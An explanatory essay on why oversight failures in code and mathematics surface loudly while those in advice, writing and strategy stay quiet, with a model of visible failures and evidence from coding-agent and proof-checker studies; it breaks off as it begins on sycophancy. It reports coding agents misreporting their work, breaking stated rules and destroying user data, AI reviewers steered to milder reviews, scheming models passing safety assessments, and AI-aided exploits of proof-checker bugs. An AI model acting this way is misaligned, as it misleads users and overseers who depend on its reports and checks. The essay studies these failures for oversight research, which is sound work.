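# Why oversight failures surface loudly in code and mathematics but quietly in open-ended judgment

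## What does it mean for an oversight failure to be loud or quiet?

AI oversight means judging what an AI system produces before people rely on it. Examples include a programmer reading a model's code before adding it to a product, a paid rater picking the better of two chatbot answers, and a safety team reviewing test results to decide whether to release a new model. The overseer may be a person or another AI system.

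Overseers sometimes approve work that is wrong. If the work is a computer program, the mistake may show up within minutes, because the program crashes. If it is career advice or a plan for a company, nothing may ever show that the approval was a mistake. People judge an overseer largely by the failures they see, so an overseer whose failures are rarely seen can get worse for a long time before anybody notices.

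### What an approval leads to

Approvals feed into training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), human raters compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers the raters prefer, and the developer then adjusts the original model so that its answers score well on that prediction. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk by Jan Leike (2023), is about scaling this method to harder tasks. RLHF rewards the answers raters approve of, which can be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that this sort of training leaves behind mainly the errors that human reviewers are least likely to catch. When a rater wrongly approves an answer, the approval also nudges the model towards giving more like it.

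Approvals also determine which models are released. Bowkis and colleagues sketch a programme in which people and AI agents together produce an "overall safety assessment" of each new model, which estimates the probability that the model is not scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor. A scheming model approved by mistake would therefore help judge whether the next model is safe.

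AI systems already do a good deal of this judging. Leike's essay *Alignment is not solved* describes what he and his colleagues at the AI company Anthropic consider their best measure of alignment. An auditing model places the model under test in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown and tries to draw out bad behaviour. A separate judge model then evaluates the record. Leike calls the method very imperfect. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, reports that in everyday work, a second copy of the AI gives a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases when asked to be critical. But AIs that launch their own reviewers sometimes instruct them in ways that produce much milder reviews.

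*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of how people oversee an AI agent that operates a computer. When participants saw the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps with summaries in between, they missed small errors that had a large effect on the result.

### Counting the failures that become visible

An oversight failure occurs when the overseer approves an output that is wrong by the standard the overseer had to apply. The standard matters. A reader who dislikes an approved poem has not found an oversight failure, while a client whose adviser passed a plan that ignores a tax has probably found one. Where no standard exists at all, the term has no use. (Overseers also reject good work, which is a real cost, but a different one.)

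An overseer's miss rate is the share of wrong outputs that it approves. The surfacing rate is the share of those wrongly approved outputs that are later exposed, within a stated time, by something other than the overseer's own judgment, such as a crash, an angry customer or a rival laboratory that cannot repeat a result. A failure is loud if failures of its type have a high surfacing rate and a short delay, and quiet if they have a low surfacing rate or a long delay. Loudness is a matter of degree, so any cut-off between loud and quiet would be arbitrary.

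The words "within a stated time" matter because an error may surface over a long period but not a shorter one. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. That error surfaced within a century, but not within the working life of a physicist in 1850. An AI developer deciding on a release this quarter needs the surfacing rate for this quarter.

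A simple model puts the pieces together:

V = N × e × m × s

N is the number of outputs the overseer judges, e is the share of them that are wrong, m is the miss rate, s is the surfacing rate, and V is the number of oversight failures that become visible. The invented figures below describe two overseers, one for code and one for advice. Each judges 1,000 outputs, of which 20% are wrong. The overseers start out equally good at the job, and then both get worse by the same amount.

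| Invented figures | Code, before | Code, after | Advice, before | Advice, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs (N × e) | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Miss rate (m) | 50% | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| Wrong approvals | 100 | 150 | 100 | 150 |
| Surfacing rate (s) | 80% | 80% | 2% | 2% |
| Visible failures (V) | 80 | 120 | 2 | 3 |

Visible failures rise by half in both domains, but a single batch is enough to reveal the change only in code. If failures surface independently, chance moves a count of 80 up or down by about nine (roughly the square root of 80), so 120 is far outside the normal variation. In advice, an overseer who had not got worse would still produce three or more visible failures in about one batch out of three. Even a manager who knew for certain that two per batch was normal would need around eight batches before the expected totals, 16 at the old miss rate and 24 at the new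 one, were two standard deviations apart. By then the overseer would have approved 1,200 pieces of wrong advice.

Comparing visible failures across the two domains is even more misleading. Someone who saw 80 failures in code and 2 in advice might conclude that the advice overseer was forty times better, although in this example both overseers miss half of what they should catch. The number of visible failures, V, also doesn't reveal the miss rate, m, within a single domain. Two visible failures could come from an overseer who misses 50% in a domain where 2% of the misses surface (200 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 2), or from an excellent overseer who misses 5% in a domain where 20% surface (200 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 2). Telling these apart requires separate information about m or the surfacing rate, s.

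The model's four factors probably depend on one another, although it treats them as independent. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI agents to produce so much research that reviewers will be under pressure to hurry, so a larger N would bring a larger m. Training on approval could lower e and raise m together. If the share of wrong outputs falls from 20% to 10% while the miss rate climbs from 50% to 90%, wrong approvals only fall from 100 to 90. Copies of one AI model also share weights and training data, so their errors tend to cluster. Real counts will then vary more than the square-root rule predicts, which makes a small count like 2 or 3 even harder to interpret.

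### Checkable, checked and self-exposing

People discussing oversight often conflate three properties of a task: whether anyone could check the result, whether anyone does, and whether an error becomes apparent when nobody is looking for it. If nobody checks, only the third property makes a failure loud.

A sudoku shows how far checkability and loudness can differ. Anyone can check a finished grid in a minute or two. But a wrong grid in a drawer stays there, and its error comes out only if someone takes the trouble to go over the rows. Long programs are often the other way round. Reading one through to see whether it is correct is slow and tedious, yet if it crashes on launch, every user finds out. (Plenty of program errors do not behave like this. A silent defect, an error in code that passes every check actually run on it, can be as quiet as bad advice.)

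Whether anyone does check depends on people's time and incentives as much as on the task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against treating the presence of a human reviewer as proof of review. The reviewer may see too little, arrive too late, have no practical way to check the work, or lack the authority to stop it. Practitioners report systems that generate large amounts of code subject to human approval, but the same work notes that the amount of code doesn't show how deeply anyone reviewed it or whether the approval step ever changed a decision. It also cites evidence that people engaged more with checking when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more noticeable. However, it acknowledges that nearly all its evidence on oversight predates agents that work for long stretches on their own.

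In the model, a check before approval affects m and an exposure after approval affects s. If a programmer runs automatic tests before approving code and one fails, she sends the code back and no oversight failure occurs. If she approves the code first and the tests run overnight, the same failed test exposes her mistake. Code therefore tends to benefit from the same information both before and after approval. Advice tends to get neither benefit because it has no equivalent of running the program.

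Audits are an in-between case. A firm that pays a second adviser to re-examine every tenth plan will expose some wrong approvals, and these count towards the surfacing rate, s. But the firm has to choose to run the audits and keep paying for them. When they stop, s falls back to the rate at which wrong approvals in that domain surface on their own.

The Redwood Research essay describes failures that surface slowly. Its author often has the sense of making decent or great progress with current AIs, especially on tasks that are hard to check, and later realises that things had been going much less well. This is one practitioner's impression, not a measurement, and it covers only the disappointments that eventually surfaced, so it cannot show how many never do.

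### How the existing vocabulary bears on loudness

Researchers have several ways of sorting tasks by how easy they are to verify. They developed most of these to study what AI systems can learn or what people can supervise, and the categories only partly match the distinction between loud and quiet failures.

The AI researcher Jason Wei proposed one of them in his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He starts from the observation that checking can be much easier than solving, as with sudoku, or about equally hard, as with adding two 900-digit numbers, or much harder. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, and finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task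 is, and he gives five conditions for verifiability:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking a given solution takes a few seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
- The result of the check tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
- The checker can rank solutions by how good they are, beyond passing or failing them.

Two of the five properties on Wei's list directly affect whether a failure is loud. The first is agreement on what counts as good, without which no outsider can show that the overseer was wrong. The second is a close match between the check's results and real quality, since a signal that goes off at random exposes little. Fast checks shorten the delay before a failure surfaces, and the capacity to run many at once makes it easier to check everything, but both help only if somebody runs the check. The ability to rank solutions matters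 for training but hardly affects whether a failure surfaces. None of the five properties requires errors to surface without anyone looking for them, so a task can have all five and still fail quietly wherever nobody applies the check.

Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to verify by doing work in advance. An answer key makes marking a competition mathematics problem trivial, and a good set of test cases replaces the tedious reading of code. Code and mathematics are easy to verify partly because people have done so much of this work. Wei's law also matters for oversight because developers can train a model directly against a reliable check, but without one they must fall back on something weaker, often human approval. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot when developers rely on such substitutes.

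Another distinction is between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues take from a November 2024 essay by Leike. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. Bowkis and colleagues give the examples of proving a mathematical result and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. The two are ends of a spectrum. They add that work that looks crisp often involves fuzzy decisions. For example, an agent that searches a model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it finds.

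Bowkis and colleagues then divide fuzzy tasks by how well people judge them. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because nobody can easily write down what makes the answer right, but it is easy to supervise because people are good at it. Hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks are those on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They class writing as easy to supervise, arguing that people can give a reliable training signal for it. That seems plausible for style and readability, but much less so for an essay's factual claims, which on Wei's account take a lot of work to check. A single piece of writing can therefore be easy to supervise in one respect and hard in another.

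How hard something is to supervise describes the miss rate, not the surfacing rate, since people may judge something badly and still soon find out they were wrong. Crispness is closer to loudness, because a clear criterion gives outsiders a standard to appeal to. The most concerning overseers are those who miss many errors and whose misses rarely surface.

How serious this is for AI development depends partly on how far people can rely on reading the work. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike reports that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, even though it focused its research on overseeing them for much of 2025. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has labels (known right answers) for don't benefit from reasoning. He is still fairly optimistic, because he expects people to be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher is doing. Bowkis and colleagues reply,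 in effect, that readable work can contain exactly the errors readers overlook. Reading helps lower m, but when it fails, something else has to expose the mistake, and Leike's argument gives less reason to expect that in fuzzy work.

The note *LLM verification* (2025) instead separates internal properties, for which human judgment is itself the ground truth, from external ones, for which the ground truth lies in the world. It treats internal properties as easy to verify and external ones as hard. But errors about internal properties can be quieter. If a joke is funny exactly when people find it funny, one rater's mistake can surface only through other people's opinions. A claim about next year's sales is hard to verify today, but if it is wrong, anyone who later compares it with that year's accounts will see the error.

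"Hard to verify" therefore covers several distinct problems. Sometimes checking is merely expensive, as with the facts in an essay, and a bigger budget would fix it. Sometimes it is slow, as with the diet, and money helps much less. Sometimes the experts cannot agree on what would count as a mistake, and neither time nor money resolves the disagreement. Verification can also be dangerous. Bowkis and colleagues note that in most fields later research or the behaviour of a real system exposes what reviewers missed, but that a developer cannot safely deploy a possibly misaligned AI where it could do serious harm and wait to see what it does. An over-optimistic safety assessment might fail very loudly, but the developer would learn of the error only through the harm it caused.

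## Why do many errors in code and mathematics announce themselves?

Mistakes in ordinary programs and calculations usually take little effort to find, and often appear within seconds and before anyone has relied on the work. People find them by running the program, seeing what happens once it is in use, checking proofs with software, or trying to reproduce each other's answers.

### Running the program

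Take a function, meaning a named piece of a program, that splits a restaurant bill. It needs the bill, the tip as a fraction of the bill and the number of people, and it returns what each person owes. In the programming language Python, a correct version takes two lines:

```python
def share(bill: float, tip: float, people: int) -> float:
    return (bill + bill * tip) / people
```

The labels `float` and `int` mark which kind of value belongs in each place: a number with a decimal point or a whole number.

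Suppose an AI makes four mistakes while writing this function. Its first draft leaves out the closing bracket after `tip`. Before Python runs anything, its parser has to turn the text into a structure that the computer can execute, and it can't do that if a bracket is never closed. Within a fraction of a second, Python stops and prints an error with the line number.

The AI adds the bracket, then writes a few more lines that ask the user how many people are at the table and pass the reply to `share`. Python delivers a typed reply as text, so a user who types 4 supplies the character "4" instead of the number. A type checker compares the kind of value each part of a program supplies with the kind the next part requires. Without running the program, it reports that `share` requires a whole number but receives text. Type checking is optional in Python. Without it, the same mistake appears a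 little later, when the program tries to divide a number by text and crashes.

After fixing that, the AI tidies the formula and drops the brackets. The line `bill + bill * tip / people` passes the parser and the type checker, but it divides only the tip among the people. A test can catch this by running the code on inputs whose correct answers are already known. For a bill of 100, a tip of 10% and four people, each person owes 27.50. The function returns 102.50, so the test fails.

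With the brackets back in place, the test passes and a programmer approves the code. A week later, a user types 0 for the number of people, and the program tries to divide by zero and crashes. Only this mistake led to an oversight failure, because the parser, the type checker and the test had stopped the others before approval.

None of these signals depends on what the programmer thought of the code or how carefully a reviewer reads it. The parser applies Python's grammar, the type checker applies fixed rules about kinds of values, and division by zero raises an error no matter who wrote the line.

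Tests are less independent than the rest, because somebody has to write them. If one AI writes both the function and its tests, the same misunderstanding can end up in both. A failed test shows only that the code and the test disagree, and the test may be wrong. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a developer who asked a coding agent (an AI system that edits files and runs commands in a software project) for more thorough tests. The agent added one that failed because it expected the year 1961, when the function had correctly returned 1936.

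Execution feedback also covers only the inputs that somebody has run. In an interview on The Peterman Post, the host quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. The bill-splitting function still has a small bug of this kind. If three people split a bill of 100 with no tip, each owes 33.333..., and a restaurant that collects 33.33 from each ends up a cent short. Nothing crashes, and the test with four people still passes. Other silent defects can be much more serious.

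### Crashes, logs and rollback

Once a program is in use, its users find mistakes that no test covered. Some users report them, but the developers don't have to rely on that. Programs commonly keep an error log, a running record of what went wrong, when, and at which line. A developer can read about a division by zero the next morning even if the person who typed 0 closed the window without reporting it.

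How quickly a mistake shows up depends mostly on how many people use the program. Suppose a mistake affects one request in 10,000. On a service that handles 10,000 requests an hour, developers can expect to see it about once an hour. On an office tool that handles 20 requests a day, they would wait 500 days on average. The same mistake is therefore loud on the busy service but fairly quiet on the office tool.

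Developers also keep earlier versions of their programs, so they can respond to a crash by restoring yesterday's version, which is called a rollback. This limits the damage and helps them find the cause. If the crashes stop, something that changed between the two versions is probably responsible. Developers can narrow this down by repeated halving. With 1,000 changes between a version that works and one that doesn't, they try the version in the middle, see which half contains the fault, and repeat. Ten trials are enough, since ten halvings can search up to 1,024 changes. The method needs an error that appears reliably, because a fault that comes and goes can send the search into the wrong half.

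Rolling back a program restores its code but may not undo what the program has already done. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one developer wanted help with passwordless login. The agent changed the project's configuration in a way that recreated the store of user accounts and destroyed the existing user data, and its later changes would have deleted the store again. The failure was obvious, but only after it was too late to prevent the loss. The developer reverted the code but had to recover the rest by hand.

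Damage that was hard to reverse was rare among the 16,118 breakdowns that Tang and colleagues identified. Only 11 breakdowns did such damage to a system, while 8.44% did damage that developers could easily undo. About three quarters of all the damaging cases affected only the code or the current task. But the share that reached outside the project, for example into a live service, was 7.82% when developers used agents from the command line, compared with 1.60% when they used them inside a code editor. Tang and colleagues think this is because command-line agents do a wider range of things, such as deploying websites and calling outside services. If agents do more of that work, rollback will undo a smaller share of the damage they can cause.

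Errors also stay hidden when users have no reason to notice them. A program with a security hole works normally until someone exploits the hole. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic scanner on code from real projects. Where agents had written more than 99% of the code, the scanner flagged 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 where humans had written all of it. Finding these took a deliberate search, and such scanners can raise false alarms or miss real holes.

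### Proof checkers

A proof on paper can't crash as a program can, so for most of the history of mathematics, only readers could find mistakes in proofs. These readers are overseers like any other. Formal checkers change this by giving mathematicians something close to the feedback programmers get from running code.

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write proofs. It treats a mathematical statement as a type, as `int` is a type in the bill-splitting program, and a proof of the statement as a value of that type. Checking a proof is then much the same operation as checking that a function which needs a whole number has received one. Here is a short theorem with its proof:

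```lean
theorem chain (A B C : Prop) (h1 : A → B) (h2 : B → C) (a : A) : C :=
  h2 (h1 a)
```

The first line sets out what the proof may use. A, B and C are statements, `h1` is a proof that A implies B, `h2` is a proof that B implies C, and `a` is a proof of A. The claim, after the last colon, is C. The second line is the whole proof, and Lean checks it from the inside outwards:

1. `h1` turns any proof of A into a proof of B. It receives `a`, which is a proof of A, so `h1 a` is a proof of B.
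2. `h2` turns any proof of B into a proof of C. It receives `h1 a`, which is a proof of B, so the whole expression is a proof of C.
3. The theorem claims C, which matches, so Lean accepts it.

The next theorem contains a well-known fallacy. If it has rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; therefore it has rained.

```lean
theorem backwards (A B : Prop) (h : A → B) (b : B) : A :=
  h b
```

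Here `h` needs a proof of A, but `b` is a proof of B. The types differ, so Lean rejects the proof and shows where they clash. A human reader might accept the step because the surrounding prose is fluent or because she already believes the conclusion, but neither affects Lean's comparison of A with B.

Real proofs would be unbearably long in this style, so people write them in a richer notation and call on tactics, which are programs that construct parts of a proof automatically. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of its reference manual, sets out what happens next. A component called the elaborator translates the user's text into a much simpler core language. The kernel, a small program at the centre of Lean, then checks that the translated proof follows the rules of that language. (In practice the elaborator would already report the clash in the fallacy above. If a faulty proof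 reached the kernel by some other route, the kernel would make the same comparison.)

Users of Lean mainly need to trust the kernel, which checks the proofs. Every tactic has to produce a proof in the core language, so a bug in a tactic does not threaten the soundness of the system, as the introduction to Lean's manual explains. A buggy tactic may fail to find a proof or may construct a bad one, which the kernel rejects. *Type Checking in Lean 4* concludes that people do not need to trust tactics at all. The same reasoning applies to a language model, which can find a proof by guessing or by a method nobody understands, because the proof still has to pass the same check as any other.

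Acceptance by Lean's kernel means only that the formal statement has a valid proof from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. Lean's guide to validating proofs lists what users still have to check, including the axioms, which are the statements that a proof takes for granted. Anyone can write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean then treats the gap as an axiom. Lean's editor shows check marks beside a proved theorem even if an earlier result that the theorem relies on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` reveals such gaps by listing everything that the proof assumes, which for a complete proof in ordinary mathematics should be at most three standard axioms.

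A checker also cannot determine whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Even a well-chosen statement covers only some of a program's behavior. The essay *who watches the watchers* examines a file-compression program proved correct in Lean. The central theorem is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than one gigabyte gives back the original. The theorem covers every file below that limit, which no amount of testing could do, but it does not cover larger files or how long the program takes. *Type Checking in Lean 4* adds that anyone who applies the conclusion to the compiled program, the version that runs on a machine, must also trust the compiler.

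Finally, the kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Several came to light in the summer of 2026. Lean's developers described the best-known case in a postmortem, which Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whether a simple rule for generating numbers always leads to 1. The disproof, which he produced with AI assistance, contained no `sorry` but was invalid because it exploited a bug in the kernel. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement that is never true and implies every other statement. The developers pushed a fix one hour after his report.

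According to release notes from Lean (2026), the bug worked even against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for proofs from sources that may be trying to cheat. Comparator builds the submitted proof in an isolated environment, checks it again outside, and confirms that it proves the requested statement. The guide to validating proofs calls for such care with unreviewed AI-generated proofs. An earlier release in the same month, from Lean (2026), fixed a different kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparator was not vulnerable to that one.

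These failures were easy to notice partly because of what the bogus proofs claimed. Nobody could accept a proof of False, and a three-day-old disproof of the Collatz conjecture was bound to attract attention. If somebody had used the same bug to prove a dull, plausible lemma, the error might well have gone unnoticed until someone rechecked the proof with a corrected kernel.

When the Lean proof checker works, check marks appear in the editor while the author is still writing. The author must first put the argument in a form that Lean can process, which is slower, and the checker gives no feedback on a proof that nobody has formalised.

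### Answers that others can confirm

Mathematicians had ways to expose mistakes long before proof checkers existed. The simplest is an answer key, which shows within seconds whether an answer is right. The result doesn't depend on the overseer's judgment because the key existed before the overseer saw the work. But a key checks only the final answer, so a solver who makes two mistakes that cancel out gets full marks. Problems that nobody has solved also have no key.

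For a new problem, two people can work separately and compare results. The more independent they are, the stronger the evidence their agreement provides. Suppose each solver gets the problem wrong 20% of the time, and a wrong solver is equally likely to give any of ten wrong answers. If they work independently, they agree on the right answer 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and on the same wrong answer 0.4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1). When they agree, they are wrong in only about 0.6% of cases. But if the second solver makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, they always agree, and they are wrong 20% of the time. Two copies of one AI model lie somewhere between these extremes.

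Lean's developers apply the same principle to the kernel. A presentation from Lean (2026) lists several kernels written by different people in different programming languages, and notes that disagreement between them exposes bugs that one kernel alone would miss. One of these kernels, *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), runs 20% to 50% slower than the official one and can check all of mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

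Checking proofs with a second kernel would have caught some of the summer's false proofs, but not all. The alternative kernel nanoda did not have the bug behind the Collatz "disproof", so running both kernels would have exposed that proof. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both the official kernel and an unrelated bug in nanoda. The August release notes from Lean (2026) contain one example of each outcome. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported a bug that the company's internal models had helped him find, an OpenAI agent built two exploits from it, and nanoda caught both. For another bug, both nanoda and the official kernel accepted the bogus proof. The developers believe that Carneiro's kernel does not have that bug. Two programs written by different people in different languages can still contain the same mistake, perhaps because both authors found the same point difficult.

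A counterexample can show that a claim is false without anyone having to solve the problem a second time. Consider the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It holds for every n from 0 to 39, but at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41. This one failure disproves the claim despite the forty successes before it, and anyone who can multiply can check it. It does not matter who found the failure, how eminent the person who believed the claim was, or how many referees had approved an argument for the claim.

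The Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades, was disproved in July 2026. It concerns maps defined by polynomials, such as a rule that takes three coordinates and produces three new ones. The derivatives of such a map determine a quantity called the Jacobian determinant. The conjecture was that whenever this determinant is a nonzero constant, another polynomial map reverses the first. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to look for a counterexample and posted the result on social media.

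The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is an explicit map in three dimensions. A sceptic can take the map's derivatives and check that their determinant is a nonzero constant. She can then show that the map has no inverse by finding two different points that it sends to the same place, because no rule could send that place back to both. She doesn't need to judge whether the AI is reliable or know how it arrived at the map. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the result in Isabelle, a proof assistant separate from Lean, and reports that verifications in Lean and elsewhere appeared on the day of the announcement.

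A counterexample can settle a question within a day of its publication, but finding one may take decades, and until then nothing reveals that the belief is false. Counterexamples also expose only false statements. If a theorem is true but its proof has a gap, the gap can go unnoticed until someone reads that part of the proof closely or tries to formalise it.

### What developers push back on

Two large collections of coding-agent sessions give some idea of how often developers object to an agent's work and what they object to. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions from 1,639 software projects. Of these, 14,789 came from developers who had published their chat histories with the tool SpecStory between September 2024 and April 2026. The other 5,785 came from an early version of SWE-chat, a dataset that Baumann and colleagues collect from developers who agree to have their sessions logged.

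Tang and colleagues looked for breakdowns between developer and agent that became visible because the developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each session and extracted candidate episodes with supporting quotations. A second pass discarded episodes that the evidence did not support, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two human experts reviewed a random 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% of them genuine. The model then assigned each episode to one or more types. On a sample of 100, its labels for the type of breakdown matched the experts' labels 84% of the time.

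| Type of breakdown | Share of episodes | What gave it away in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a rule the developer had stated | 38.33% | Existing user data had gone |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | The developer could not find the next page |
| Misreporting its own work | 22.58% | A database error when the developer tried the feature |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | A failed test |
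| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.56% | A second build gave the same errors |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | The agent reported a change nobody had requested |
| Malformed commands | 2.87% | An error message from the command line |

The last column comes from the seven cases that Tang and colleagues print, one for each type. They chose these cases as illustrations and did not count how developers noticed breakdowns across the whole dataset, so the cases illustrate the mechanisms but cannot show how common each kind of signal is. In the misreporting case, a developer asked the agent to confirm, item by item, that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error about a missing database column. The agent, acting as overseer, had approved faulty work, and running the program exposed the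 mistake by the developer's next message. In the misdiagnosis case, the agent insisted that the files behind a build failure did not exist in the project. The developer ran the build again, and the same files produced the same errors.

Execution feedback can also help an agent correct itself. Tang and colleagues report that agents corrected 20.21% of malformed commands without help, because the error message usually appears at once. That percentage must cover only the cases whose resolution is visible in the log, since agents corrected themselves in only about 45 of all 16,118 episodes. In 90.67% of episodes, the conversation does not show how the matter ended. In 91.49% of the remaining episodes, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected.

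Running the code would often not reveal the most common type of breakdown. For example, a program works equally well whether or not the agent followed a request to keep the change small. Developers notice because they remember what they asked for, and when they object, oversight has worked. The 16,118 episodes therefore mix mistakes that developers caught by their own judgment with mistakes that surfaced later through a crash or an error message.

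Tang and colleagues count a breakdown only if the developer pushed back in the conversation. Their data therefore omit faulty lines that a developer repaired without comment or accepted without noticing the fault. Because the study gives no total for mistakes, readers can't work out what share of them surfaced. Tang and colleagues also point out that the omissions are uneven, because people tend to complain about a broken rule but fix a small coding error themselves. Faulty code may well be more common, relative to the other types, than the table suggests.

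Baumann and colleagues measure how often users push back, which includes corrections, rejections and reports that something failed. Their September 2026 release contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users push back after about 46% of prompts and interrupt the agent in another 4.5%, for a total of 50.2%. (The first release, with 6,000 sessions, gave 44% across *SWE-chat* as a whole.) A failure report often passes on a signal from running the code, while a correction may rest only on the user's own reading. The 46% includes both, so it does not measure how often execution exposes a mistake.

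The pushback rate is also roughly nine times the breakdown rate in the other study. In command-line sessions, most of them from SWE-chat, Tang and colleagues find about one breakdown for every 20 user messages (0.051 per message). Part of the gap must come from definitions. One breakdown can run over several messages, Tang and colleagues threw out nearly half of their candidates for lack of evidence, and a user who says "make it blue instead" may be correcting an agent that did nothing wrong. These questions have to be settled before pushback can be used as a measure of error. Both datasets also come from people who chose to publish their sessions, mostly early adopters, and both rely on language models for the labelling.

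Tang and colleagues find that breakdowns per message have become less frequent over time. Faulty code and misdiagnosis make up a falling share of them, while broken rules and misreported work make up a rising share, although the rise for misreporting is not statistically significant within editor sessions or command-line sessions taken separately. The researchers suggest that training may reward what is easy to measure, such as passing tests, more than following instructions and reporting honestly. That would fit the idea that AI developers train away the errors that execution exposes and leave the others behind. Another explanation is that programmers now read less of the code and so complain less about it. Because the data consist only of complaints, they cannot be used to tell which explanation is right.

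Even in programming, many mistakes come to light because someone looks for them. Baumann and colleagues observe in SWE-chat that agents rarely signal uncertainty and that users typically catch errors only when they actively inspect the output. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote practically all the code that the user kept rose from under 20% in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. Users kept 65.0% of what the agent wrote in those sessions, against 55.9% in sessions where both wrote code, and Baumann and colleagues say that this may reflect either better output or less scrutiny. Users pushed back about as often in both kinds of session, so they were not simply accepting everything.

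## Why do mistakes in advice, writing, strategy and ethics stay quiet?

Over the years, programmers also learn from crashes and failed tests which code to distrust. Someone who approves a speech, a business plan or personal advice gets far less feedback of this kind. Psychologists who study expertise have examined when experience improves judgment and when it only increases confidence, and their findings explain much of the difference.

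### When experience teaches and when it misleads

Early in the twentieth century, a physician in a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever before anyone else could. He believed he could detect the disease from the tongue, so he felt patients' tongues and predicted who would develop it. His predictions kept coming true because he was carrying the infection from one patient to the next on his hands. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) retells this story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas. Robin Hogarth had used it in 2001 to introduce the idea of a wicked learning environment, in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and people can connect each outcome with the judgment that led to it.

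Hogarth and colleagues call an environment wicked when the cases people learn from differ systematically from the cases they later have to judge. Seeing more of the same cases may then not help. The physician, for example, could have examined a thousand tongues and only become more sure of himself. Random noise alone doesn't make an environment wicked. If a hiring test predicts job performance only loosely, a manager who sees enough candidates can still learn roughly how far to trust it.

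Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for intuitive expertise*, came to a similar view from opposite starting points. Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgment, and Klein had studied impressive experts such as fire commanders. They agreed that people develop reliable intuition only if their environment is regular enough to contain valid cues and they can learn those cues through practice with quick, clear feedback. A nurse who senses that an infant is falling ill meets both conditions, because infection has early signs and she soon learns whether she was right. A trader who senses that a share will rise does not meet the first, because any public information that predicted the rise would already have moved the price.

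People can't tell by introspection which kind of intuition they have. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, and that a professional can have real skill in one part of a job and little in another. They give the example of auditors, who may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Similarly, an editor who reviews an AI's draft of a company strategy could be excellent at judging whether the document reads well but poor at judging whether the plan will work, and feel equally sure about both.

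Kind environments and loud failures are closely related, but one can occur without the other. Hogarth's terms "kind" and "wicked" describe what the person judging gets to learn, while loudness depends on whether anything exposes the mistake. A paid rater who compares chatbot answers may never learn what became of them, even if some contained code that crashed an hour later. Those failures were loud, but the rater's environment was still wicked. In much open-ended work, neither the overseer nor anyone else learns of the mistake, for reasons that differ between advice, strategy, writing and ethics.

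### Advice that pleases the person judging it

People who ask for advice usually judge it themselves, as soon as they receive it. They know then whether they like it, but seldom whether it will help them. If they often like advice that doesn't help, an adviser can give bad advice for years and still win approval.

Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to flatter users and agree with them too readily, is the best-studied case. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Science, March 2026; preprint October 2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how common sycophancy is and how it affects people.

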